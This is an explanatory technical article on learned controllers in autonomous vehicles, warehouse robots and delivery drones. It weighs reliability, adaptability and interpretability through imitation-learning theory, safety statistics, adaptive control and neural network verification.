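# Reliability, adaptability and interpretability in learned controllers for autonomous vehicles, warehouse robots and delivery drones

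## What learned controllers are and how the three properties are measured

A learned controller is software that chooses a machine's movements and whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data instead of writing by hand. It carries out a policy, a rule that maps what the machine observes to what it does next. Engineers can also write policies by hand, as they do for thermostats. Self-driving cars, warehouse robots and delivery drones combine written and learned policies. The people who build, approve and repair these machines want the combination to behave safely (reliability), cope with conditions its designers did not foresee (adaptability) and make sense on inspection (interpretability). Engineers often report that they improved one of these properties at the expense of another. Whether that trade-off was necessary depends on which parts of the machine learn and how engineers measure the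 three properties.

### What each machine has to decide

A robotaxi has to plan its path for the next few seconds several times a second. *Design Space of Behaviour Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Ilievski, Sedwards and colleagues, 2019) splits that job into layers. Mission planning picks the roads, behaviour planning picks a manoeuvre such as slowing or stopping, and local planning turns the manoeuvre into a smooth trajectory for the steering and brakes to follow. Picking the roads is ordinary satellite navigation, but learning has spread through the layers between that and the control of the steering and brakes. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), learned models in its robotaxis combine camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data, predict what other road users will do, and generate the car's trajectory. Conventional code is still used to follow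 the trajectory. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021), which argued on behalf of the British firm Wayve for replacing most of the older design with one network, nevertheless described classical control as still very effective at this task.

Waymo's cars also have a separate layer that checks each trajectory before the car follows it. This layer resembles a safety filter, a simple, checkable component that overrides a learned controller when the controller's action would break a stated safety condition, but it may not be simple. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the layer as "AI-based" with hard physical constraints, and does not disclose how much of it engineers wrote by hand.

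A warehouse controller has to coordinate hundreds of robots at once. Amazon Robotics' *DeepFleet* (2025) models the floor as a network of locations on which each robot can drive forward, rotate, load, unload or wait. Getting every robot to its goal without collisions is called multi-agent path finding, and hand-written search methods long gave the best results. In one of these methods, a robot blocking a more urgent one temporarily takes on the urgent robot's priority so that it can move aside first. Such methods work well when robots are modelled abstractly but perform poorly when the model includes real dynamics. Since 2024, several groups have used learned models to guide the search. DeepFleet's models forecast robot movements up to a minute ahead. Amazon scored the forecasts against recordings and did not use the models to steer live robots in those tests.

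A picking arm must decide how to approach and grip an object it may never have handled. The most capable policies for this task are vision-language-action models, which take images and text as input and produce text and movements. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes them as well short of human-level reliability.

A delivery drone has to set the thrust of each rotor many times a second, follow a route, and swerve or climb when a wire or another aircraft appears. In the standard design, feedback laws written by engineers set the thrust, a conventional planner plots the route, and learning is used mainly to recognize obstacles and landing spots. Research drones also use learning for parts of the thrust control. It is hard to tell from public documents how far commercial operators have adopted this approach.

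### Two ways of fitting a policy to data

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert. Engineers record what a human driver saw, *o*, and did, *a*, then adjust the policy π to minimize the total error between π(*o*) and *a* over all the recordings. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) traces the method in driving back to ALVINN, a 1989 network that turned a camera image of 30 by 32 points into a steering direction. The recordings are plentiful, but they mostly show situations that competent drivers get into. If the policy steers slightly wide, the car enters a situation with fewer recorded examples to guide its next action, and the errors can compound until the car leaves its route or hits something. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those it meets in use, and here the policy's own mistakes produce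 it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to add artificial disturbances to the training data so that it also includes examples of recovery.

Reinforcement learning needs no expert. Engineers write a reward function, with points for progress and penalties for collisions, and an algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the expected total reward. Because the policy acts during training, it encounters the consequences of its own mistakes. However, training takes an enormous number of trials, most of which have to happen in simulation, and the policy will learn to maximize a badly written reward as readily as a good one. Guan and colleagues find reinforcement learning less common than imitation in research on whole driving systems, and most useful as a supplement. The two methods can be combined.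 Waymo, for example, trains its driving models with rewards in a simulator and has also drawn heavily on recorded human driving.

### One network or several modules

A modular system has separate perception, prediction and planning parts that pass readable outputs to one another, such as a list of nearby vehicles with their positions and speeds. An end-to-end model is one network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into planned movement. The modular design lets engineers trace a malfunction to a module, which *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) names as its main advantage. But later modules lose whatever the readable outputs leave out. Hawke and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian walking a bicycle, who may not fit any category engineers defined in advance. Training an end-to-end model adjusts every stage to reduce errors in the final plan,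 so the network can keep whatever information driving needs. It can also learn a shortcut, such as relying on the car's current speed and making little use of the cameras, and such a fault is harder to locate than one in a modular system.

Companies disagree about whether to rely on a single end-to-end network, and each favours the approach it sells. Wayve argues that its single network adapts more easily to new cities, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Their designs differ less than these positions suggest. Waymo trains its model end to end but also keeps readable objects and road maps alongside the network's internal codes, and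 many research systems called "end-to-end" do much the same. It is more useful to ask which readable quantities still exist while the machine is running, and whether its plan depends on them, than to ask whether a system is end-to-end.

### Reliability: counting failures

Reliability is how rarely a controller fails under stated conditions, together with how well that failure rate is known. The stated conditions are usually the operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which the machine is approved to operate. Analysts divide the number of failures by exposure, which is commonly measured in miles for cars, tasks for robot arms and flight hours for drones. The choice of measure can hide a weakness. For example, a car fails if it drives between cones that close a road for repairs, but few miles contain a closed road, so a fleet can fail at many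 closures and still have an excellent record per mile. One such weakness led Waymo to recall thousands of robotaxis in June 2026, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

If failures are independent and the underlying rate is steady, the uncertainty in a measured failure rate can be calculated. After *n* trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, so a car that has handled 1,000 closures perfectly may still fail at about one in 330. Five failures in a million miles are compatible with a true rate of 1.6 to 11.7 per million miles. The assumption of a steady rate is the doubtful one, since each software update may change the rate.

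Failures on the road are too rare and too dangerous to be the only measure, so most research relies on substitutes. In an open-loop test, evaluators give the controller recorded sensor data and compare its planned path with the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the controller's actions change what it sees next. A policy could score well on every recorded frame of the cone scene but drift a little further toward the gap with each step once it controls the car. Closed-loop simulation reveals this drift, but it depends on simulated traffic that may behave unrealistically. *DriveE2E* (2025) replays recorded traffic in a closed-loop simulation, so the car's view changes as it moves but the surrounding vehicles never react to it.

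### Adaptability: measuring the drop

Adaptability is how well a controller copes with new conditions. The natural measure is how much performance it loses at a new site, in new weather or with a new load. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses 100 pairs of routes in the driving simulator CARLA. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic conditions and differ in only one feature. The relative change in performance is (new score − old score) / old score. Across seven learned models, the success rate fell by 22.8% on average. One model, SimLingo, succeeded on 79.3% of the original routes and 55.0% of the changed ones, a relative fall of 30.6%.

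Two *Fail2Drive* scenes show why the pairing matters. In one, a cone stands in the neighbouring lane and the vehicle should drive on, but a model that has merely linked cones with lane changes gets this wrong. In the other, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road. The vehicle should stop and wait, and a model that has only practised driving around obstacles will fail. The four strongest models lost over half of their combined score on scenes of this second type, which demand unfamiliar behaviour. A rule-based planner lost almost nothing, but it read the true positions of objects from the simulator, and Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to cover these scenes. The comparison is therefore no evidence that written rules adapt better.

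A controller can cope with the cones in three ways, and the dangers differ.

A learned controller can handle new scenes without changing, by applying what it has already learned. The advantage is that engineers have tested the same version that runs on the road. But the controller may make a confident error in a scene unlike its training data. Roadworks are a good place to look for such errors because, as *WorkDrive* (2026) points out, cones and barrels change where vehicles can drive, and the patterns of routine driving no longer hold.

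A learned controller can adjust during operation, as a drone does when it corrects its thrust for a heavier parcel, so its behaviour in service may be one that nobody tested. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) separates implicit adaptation, which happens inside a model and is hard to audit, from explicit adaptation, which can be inspected. A running estimate of the parcel's weight would be explicit, because engineers can read and cap it. A network that flies the drone differently after a few seconds of odd motion would be adapting implicitly.

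Engineers can instead retrain a controller between releases. *ROADWork* (2024) collected images and videos of work zones and found that large pretrained models did poorly on them, while baselines built for these scenes did significantly better. Waymo flags poor driving in its fleet's records, generates better alternatives as training data, and tests the result in simulation before release. Retraining between releases leaves time for scrutiny, but the fleet remains exposed to the problem until the new version arrives, and a change that improves driving around cones may make something else worse. Strictly, the miles driven by the old version are evidence only about that version.

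### Interpretability: predicting and correcting

Interpretability is how well a person can predict, explain and correct a controller's behaviour by examining its workings. An explanation must be faithful, meaning that it identifies what caused the action rather than just sounding plausible. An intervention tests this by changing one part of the model or its input to see whether the output changes.

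In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) modified an experimental planner from the robotaxi company Motional. The planner generates candidate trajectories, scores each for how closely it resembles human driving, and picks the highest-scoring one. The researchers replaced its last layer with a classifier that assigns labels such as "approaching stopped vehicle", followed by a new scoring layer that receives only those labels. On a test site, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the display showed the stopped-vehicle label peaking just before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.

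So the labels predicted the car's behaviour better than an experienced driver's intuition did. In an online study of 120 people, those who saw the explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken first guesses (3.37 against 5.46 on average). The labels are faithful in that the score has to pass through them. But they are rather inaccurate as descriptions of the scene, with a precision of only 23% on held-out data, and they cannot explain why the planner registers a stopped vehicle on an empty road. Correcting the fault is a further step, and Motional's own account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), credits the explanation with helping the team resolve it but does not describe the repair. Other researchers look for readable features inside the original network, for example with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite another network's internal activity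 as a few active features, which people can then try to name.

### When a conflict is real

A trade-off is real when no available design improves one property without worsening another. "Available" has to mean buildable with present methods, sensors, computing power and money, because otherwise the test has no answer. Two designs, one more reliable and the other easier to understand, are not enough to establish a trade-off, because a third available design might be at least as good as both on all three properties. The apparent conflict would then be an engineering shortfall.

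By this test the Motional planner had a shortfall. Adding the labels changed its driving scores in simulation by less than 1%, so its opacity had given it almost no measurable advantage on those scores. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* reports a stronger result. When the researchers forced a model's learned features to be more diverse, the model became easier to interpret and also committed fewer infractions in the CARLA simulator. These results are evidence against a general rule that more interpretable controllers are less reliable. They leave open whether the best designs face that tradeoff, and how adaptability is affected.

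The cones can produce either a shortfall or a real conflict. A car that halts at every cone will never enter a closed road, but it will also stay stopped needlessly beside a cone in the next lane. This is a shortfall, because better recognition of cone layouts would fix it. But if an open road and a closed one give identical sensor readings in fog, any policy, learned or hand-written, must either stop needlessly on the open road or enter the closed one. This conflict remains until someone adds a sensor or another source of information that distinguishes the two roads.

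Different parts of this question need different kinds of evidence. Theory can show that a conflict applies to every possible controller, but only under assumptions that real machines may not meet. A formal proof covers one controller in one mathematical model of its surroundings. Controlled experiments, in simulation or on hardware, can isolate what caused a change in performance, though the result may not carry over to ordinary service. Fleet statistics come from ordinary service but rarely reveal which component was responsible for the performance. Accident and recall reports can reconstruct a single failure in detail but provide little information about how common it is. None of these can settle whether an explanation is faithful. To test that, researchers have to change something inside the model and observe what the machine does.

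## What theory says about conflict between the three properties

Theoretical arguments that reliability, adaptability and interpretability conflict rest on theorems, statistical limits and tendencies. A statistical limit restricts what anyone can learn about a controller from a given amount of data, so the controller may be better or worse than the data can show. A tendency is a result that training often produces but that a better method might avoid.

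### Compounding error

The best-known theorem concerns imitation learning. Suppose a drive lasts *T* steps and each wrong action costs 1, so the worst possible drive costs *T*. In the situations the expert gets into, the imitator picks a wrong action with average probability *e* per step. After its first mistake it may be somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong too. A first mistake at step *t* then costs *T* − *t* + 1. If the risk is *e* at every step, the expected cost is at most

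*e* × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *eT*(*T* + 1)/2.

With *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100 this comes to 5.05. The expected cost can be about twice as high, because *e* is an average over the steps and all of the risk may fall on the first one. Then *Te*, or 10%, of drives go wrong immediately and cost 100 each, for an expected cost of *T*²*e* = 10. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) credits this bound to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell and notes that some problems reach it. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the expected cost would be *Te* = 0.1.

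Their remedy, DAgger, lets the imitator drive, has the expert label each situation it reaches with the correct action, retrains the imitator on everything collected so far, and repeats. Now *e* measures mistakes in the situations the imitator reaches. To bound the cost, suppose the imitator drives for a while and the expert then takes over. Moving the handover one step later adds at most *u* to the cost if the imitator errs at that step, and nothing if it acts correctly. It takes *T* such moves to go from the expert driving throughout to the imitator driving throughout, so the extra cost is at most *uTe*. With *u* = 1 this is 0.1, a hundredth of the worst case for plain imitation.

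The improvement depends on being able to recover from a mistake. Where one wrong action ends in a crash, *u* can be as large as *T* and the bound rises back to 10. The comparison also uses the same *e* for both imitators, although matching an expert in many unusual situations may be harder than matching one on a normal drive. Somebody also has to supply the labels, and de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) point out in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that engineers may be unable to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained model creates.

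The quadratic bound motivated many interactive methods like DAgger. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that plain imitation avoids this bound under some conditions. Their method uses log loss, a training objective that penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. Their calculation starts from the number of recorded drives, *n*, instead of from *e*. If *n* = 1,000 and *T* = 100, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the older analysis gives *e* ≈ 1/*n* = 0.001, and so a cost of *T*²/*n* = 10. Foster and colleagues proved that with log loss, the share of whole drives containing any disagreement with the expert is about 1/*n*. Such a drive has a cost of at most *T*, so the expected cost is about *T*/*n* = 0.1, without any interaction. The proof uses the fact that, if the expert is deterministic, the chance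 that the learned controller and the expert disagree somewhere during a drive is the same whichever of them is driving.

That result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the model can represent the expert exactly, and that the model uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all models do. Under these conditions, interactive training offers no general advantage. In simulation, Foster and colleagues trained imitators of a walking robot and of an Atari player, and longer tasks did not make them worse. But human drivers vary, and with a variable expert the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as *T*². *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also cites work by Rohatgi and colleagues in which errors amplify again when the model cannot represent the expert.

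Steering angles are continuous, so an imitator will practically never match one exactly. By the count used above it errs at every step, and the bounds become useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured the size of the errors instead. They proved that for a smooth, deterministic imitator, the error in operation can exceed the error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds even for machines that settle down by themselves after a disturbance. The proof uses two machines that cannot be distinguished from the recordings, where the corrections that steady one make the other unstable. In a simulation of such a case, sending no commands eventually worked better than every learned policy.

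Some methods can avoid this problem. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that plain imitation works if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) obtains a similar guarantee by adding noise while the expert acts. Another method is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) attributes the benefit to predicting actions from past states, since a policy that acts on delayed observations does just as well. Both kinds of policy react late to a pedestrian who steps out, so they become more stable but less able to respond to surprises. If the machine is unstable when left alone, every method that learns only from expert recordings fails in the worst case.

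So compounding error is a theorem, or several, about worst cases in learning from fixed recordings. Interpretability does not enter into it directly.

### Causal confusion

Giving an imitation learner more information often makes it perform worse. De Haan and colleagues illustrate this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the driver brakes for 20 frames, the light is on for the last 19, so a model that brakes whenever the light is on gets only the first frame wrong. Its error on the recordings is tiny, but on the road it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

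Testing on held-out recordings does not expose the fault, because the expert was driving in those too and the light still accompanies the braking. de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in the Atari game Pong by printing the player's previous action on the screen. The imitator trained on this screen predicted held-out recordings better than one trained on the plain screen, but played worse. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V, which compared two driving models that were identical except that one received the car's recent path. The model with the history had the better validation perplexity (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but covered 145 units of distance against 269 and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The spreads of the collision figures overlap, but the model without the history also covered more distance and needed fewer interventions.

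A model can rely on such a correlation for a long time without failing. In *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to make coffee with a cup that is always beside a bowl during training. It may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works until someone moves the bowl.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network to act on many different subsets of its inputs, then find the right subset by intervention. Either an expert says what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions, or the network drives with different subsets and engineers compare the results. The number of subsets doubles with each added input, and *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) works with images encoded as 153,600 numbers, far too many to try every subset. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation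 Histories* (2020) avoids the search and needs no driving during training, but it addresses only one known cause of the problem, the previous action.

Causal confusion is a tendency in training rather than an unavoidable conflict. For example, a controller trained on recordings of human driving may learn to brake when the dashboard brake light is on, although the light comes on because the driver is braking. The best policy that can see the dashboard is at least as good as the best one that cannot, because it can ignore the light. However, several policies fit the recordings about equally well, and training settles on a bad one. Interpretability helps reliability here, because an engineer who can tell that the controller is braking in response to the light can mask the light from its input.

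### The cost of demonstrating reliability

A controller may be very safe long before anyone can show it. Suppose deaths occur independently at a steady rate of *p* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about exp(−*np*) when *p* is small. After *n* miles without a death, analysts can reject at 95% confidence any rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting exp(−*np*) = 0.05 gives *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the limit is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the earlier example of road closures used it.

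*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, estimates that there were 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. A fleet would have to drive 3/(1.10 × 10⁻⁸), or about 273 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. With one death, it would need about 431 million miles. Newer estimates cover only part of a year and change the death-free requirement little. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would require 303 million miles, and the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) gives 1.12 for the first half, which would require 268 million.

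Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes far more driving. Suppose its true death rate is 20% lower. Over 4.9 billion miles, human drivers at the 2025 rate would be involved in about 54 deaths and the fleet in about 43. That gap of 11 is just large enough to show an improvement at 95% confidence, but about half the time the observed gap would be too small by chance. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, found that demonstrating safety could take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would have taken the fleets of the time tens or hundreds of years. The lower end now looks more attainable, since Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by 2026, though judging its safety record requires fleet statistics.

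Crashes are more common than deaths, so comparing crash rates takes fewer miles of driving. Peter Bishop of the safety consultancy Adelard replied to the RAND report in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016) that this comparison would need only about a million miles. He noted that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags. But a low crash rate is good evidence of a low death rate only if driverless crashes are no deadlier than human ones.

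Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and gets a new software version every month. If the evidence for each version has to start from zero, a month without a death shows only that the death rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, which is 27 times the human rate. To show that the fleet's rate is no higher than the human one, the company would have to freeze the software for 27 months. This looks like a direct conflict between adaptability by retraining and demonstrated reliability.

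If engineers can show that an update changes the controller's behavior in only 1% of miles, the miles driven before the update still count as evidence about the other 99%. But this alone does not reduce the number of miles the fleet must drive after the update. In a month the fleet covers only 100,000 miles of the changed kind, so the bound on the death rate within those miles is 100 times looser than the bound from all the month's miles would be, which exactly cancels their being 100 times rarer.

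Testing only the situations that an update changes takes far fewer miles than testing in ordinary driving. Suppose the update may add at most a tenth of the human death rate overall. Showing that it stays within this limit would take 2.7 billion miles of ordinary driving, or 27 million miles in the changed situations alone. That is still too many for a test track, but simulators can run them, provided the simulated crashes resemble real ones.

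The 1% figure is the weak point, because retraining a single large network can shift its outputs slightly almost everywhere. In that case, assuming that testing must restart from zero is closer to the truth. A change confined to a readable module is easier to bound, although later modules may react to it in unexpected ways. How much new testing the rule of three requires after an update therefore depends on how well engineers understand what they changed.

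### Controllers that adjust themselves

An adaptive controller changes its own settings during operation, and a proof that it is stable may fail on the real machine. Take a drone that corrects its vertical speed. Let *y* be the difference from the target speed and *u* the controller's correction to the thrust, in convenient units. The engineers' model is

d*y*/d*t* = −*y* + *u*, with *u* = −*ky*.

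The gain *k* sets how strongly the drone corrects an error *y*. Because the load is unknown, the controller raises the gain as long as it measures an error, by the rule d*k*/d*t* = *y*². In the model, the error follows d*y*/d*t* = −(1 + *k*)*y*, so it shrinks towards zero whatever the gain, and the gain levels off as the error shrinks.

Real motors and propellers respond late. Suppose the model leaves out two successive lags in the thrust, each a tenth of a second long. By the Routh criterion, a standard stability test, the error then dies away only while *k* is below 24.2. Above that limit, corrections arrive after the error has changed sign and make it bigger. The rule for adjusting the gain never lowers it, and sensor noise keeps the measured error from settling at zero. If the noise keeps the average of *y*² at 0.01, the gain rises by 0.01 a second and crosses the limit after about 40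 minutes of apparently faultless flight. Rohrs and colleagues drew attention to this kind of failure in 1985.

This example proves that a controller can be stable in the model but unstable in the machine, though not that every adaptive controller fails. Engineers can stop the adjustment when the error is no larger than the noise, or cap the gain at, say, 12. The cap improves reliability but reduces adaptability, since the controller can no longer handle a load that needs a gain of 15. A better estimate of the lag allows a higher cap, so less adaptability is lost. A cap also requires explicit adaptation, because a network that adapts implicitly has no obvious number to limit.

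### Interpretability against accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She criticises a famous chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which shows accuracy falling as explainability rises but has no data behind it and no units on its axes. Her case is strongest for data with meaningful features, such as a defendant's age and number of past crimes, where simple and complex models often do equally well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Interpretable results helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

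Other comparisons have mixed results. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two. In one, on 16 drug-research tasks, the best opaque models beat the main readable one by an average of less than 5% in accuracy. The other, on public policy problems, showed no direct trade-off.

A camera image does not come with such features. Rudin maintains that some forms of interpretability don't reduce accuracy in computer vision either, though this is a weaker claim than the one she makes about tables of data. Bellone, Sell and Soe, in *Glass-Box Automated Driving*, think a fully readable driving system is probably impractical, since decision trees and written rules may miss the finer judgements that traffic requires. They recommend readable decision-making on top of opaque perception. They don't test this in an experiment, but Paleja, Niu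 and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, offer some evidence about the decision-making. They used reinforcement learning to train small decision trees, with a simple formula at the end of each branch to set the steering or acceleration. In simulated driving, the trees matched the baselines or beat them by up to 33%, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the deep networks. The trees take as input a list of numbers describing the state of the road, so another system has to produce that list.

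Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain how both sides can be right. They avoid defining interpretability and treat it as a constraint: out of all the models engineers could train, somebody judges a subset acceptable. The error of a trained model then has two parts,

error = (error of the best model in the set) + (extra error from choosing with limited data).

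Restricting the set to interpretable models cannot lower the error of the best model in it, and may raise that error by excluding a better one. It often reduces the extra error caused by limited data, because a smaller set offers fewer ways to be misled by a small sample. Suppose the best opaque model errs 2% of the time and the best interpretable one 3%. If scarce data add 5 percentage points to the opaque model's error and 1 point to the interpretable one's, the interpretable model has the lower error, at 4% against 7%. With unlimited data the extra error vanishes and the opaque model has the lower error, at 2% against 3%. There is no trade-off if some interpretable model is as good as any other. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) says the conflict arises when no accurate model is interpretable. Robotaxi companies have recorded vast amounts of ordinary driving, which favours the larger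 set of models. They have recorded far fewer closed freeways, where the smaller set could still give lower error.

Dziugaite and colleagues also describe a conflict that remains even when an accurate, readable model exists. Consider rules of the form "brake if everything on list 1 is true, or everything on list 2, or everything on list 3", built from yes-or-no inputs. Finding an accurate rule of this form is intractable in general, unless a widely disbelieved conjecture (RP = NP) is true. An algorithm can efficiently learn an equivalent rule written as one long list of three-part conditions, but it must consider up to 64,000 conditions for 20 inputs, and hardly anybody could follow the resulting rule. The intractability theorem is about the hardest cases, so algorithms may still find short rules in practice.

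### Whether the three can be had together

None of these results proves that a controller cannot be reliable, adaptable and interpretable at once. Such a theorem would have to exclude easy tasks, where a short written rule already has all three properties. For example, a rule that stops a warehouse robot when its bumper touches something is dependable, works in any building, and can be understood by anyone who reads it.

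Combining the separate results gives something close to a three-way conflict. Suppose a team uses only readable models, and none can represent the expert exactly. The result of Foster and colleagues then no longer applies, and errors may compound. If the restriction raises the error rate per step from 0.001 to 0.002, the worst-case cost over 100 steps rises from 10 to 20. Training the model on its own mistakes can reduce that cost, but it produces a series of new versions, each of which weakens the evidence from the miles already driven.

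Each step in this argument can fail, and whether it does depends on the particular machine. The set of readable models may include one that is good enough, as seems to have been the case for Paleja's trees. The car may be able to recover from its mistakes, and a readable change may be small enough that most of the old evidence still holds.

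## What can be proved about a particular controller

A fleet may have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show statistically that it is safe. A proof requires no driving because it covers every situation of a stated kind. To get one, engineers can analyse the learned network itself, or leave it unanalysed and add a component that overrides it before it does something dangerous. Both kinds of proof hold only under their stated conditions, and some of the conditions that matter on a road are very hard to write down.

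### Checking the network itself

The classic case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally looked up its advice in a 2 GB table. To save memory, its developers trained 45 small networks to replace the table, which together take up less than 3 MB. Each network receives five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, but no raw sensor data. It scores five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means that the aircraft can hold its course. The system then gives the advice with the lowest score.

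Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs vary continuously, so a network can still give bad advice between the tested points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten requirements as inequalities and built a program that searches for an input that violates a given requirement. If the search finishes without finding one, the requirement holds for every input in the stated range.

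Seven of the ten requirements held in every case the program finished. It ran out of time on 4 of the 45 networks for one of those seven, and on an eighth requirement. Among the seven that held, none of the 42 networks tested ever advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, and one network always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

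It found violations of the other two. One requirement was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. Thirty-five networks violated it, but the team decided this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the requirement was at fault. The second violation was a real error. When the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", a network should output either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict", and the program found an input where it did neither. Simulations had already shown signs of this problem, and the team planned to retrain the network.

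Each of the ten requirements concerns a single piece of advice, and none requires that the aircraft avoid each other. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to show that following the advice prevents collisions.

### Why the search is hard

These networks are built from units called ReLUs, which output max(0, *x*): a positive input passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. If we know which of the two cases applies to every unit, the whole network reduces to a linear formula and the check is easy. The trouble is the number of combinations. Take a network with two units that computes

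max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*),

and suppose we want to prove that its output never exceeds 1 for *x* between −1 and 1. There are four combinations. If only the first unit is active, the output is *x*, and if only the second is, the output is −*x*. The remaining two combinations occur only at *x* = 0. The output is at most 1 in all four, so the requirement holds. With 300 units, the size of an ACAS Xu network, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their program postpones the choice between cases for as long as it can, and often found that fixing about a tenth of the units settled the rest.

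The best current tools mostly calculate bounds instead. In the small example, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. If the tool splits the range at *x* = 0, one unit outputs zero in each half, so the bound drops to 1, which completes the proof. Tools repeat this bounding and splitting on graphics processors, many pieces at a time.

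*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query. These included the queries on which the 2017 program had run out of time.

| Network | Parameters | Requirement | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | The drone settles down after a disturbance | 68 proved, 12 violated, of 80 |
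| ACAS Xu, each network | 13,000 | The ten requirements above | 139 proved, 47 violated, of 186 |
| Controller for a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | The output stays close to a linear formula | 59 proved, 1 violated, of 60 |
| Traffic-sign recognisers | 0.9–1.8 million | The answer survives changes to the pixels | 0 proved, 36 violated, of 45 |
| VGG16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | The answer survives changes to the pixels | 18 proved, of 18 |

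The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tools had little trouble with the largest network, VGG16, but none proved anything about the far smaller traffic-sign networks. The property to be proved matters more than size. The proofs about VGG16 cover changes to particular photographs, from one pixel to all 150,528, and don't apply to other photographs.

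The taxiing controller is the closest of these to a camera-driven vehicle's, because it steers from images. To verify it, researchers attached it to a second network that generates an image of the taxiway from four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers for variation in the surroundings. Using these inputs instead of thousands of pixels makes the proof feasible. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply if, for example, fog makes a real taxiway look unlike any of them.

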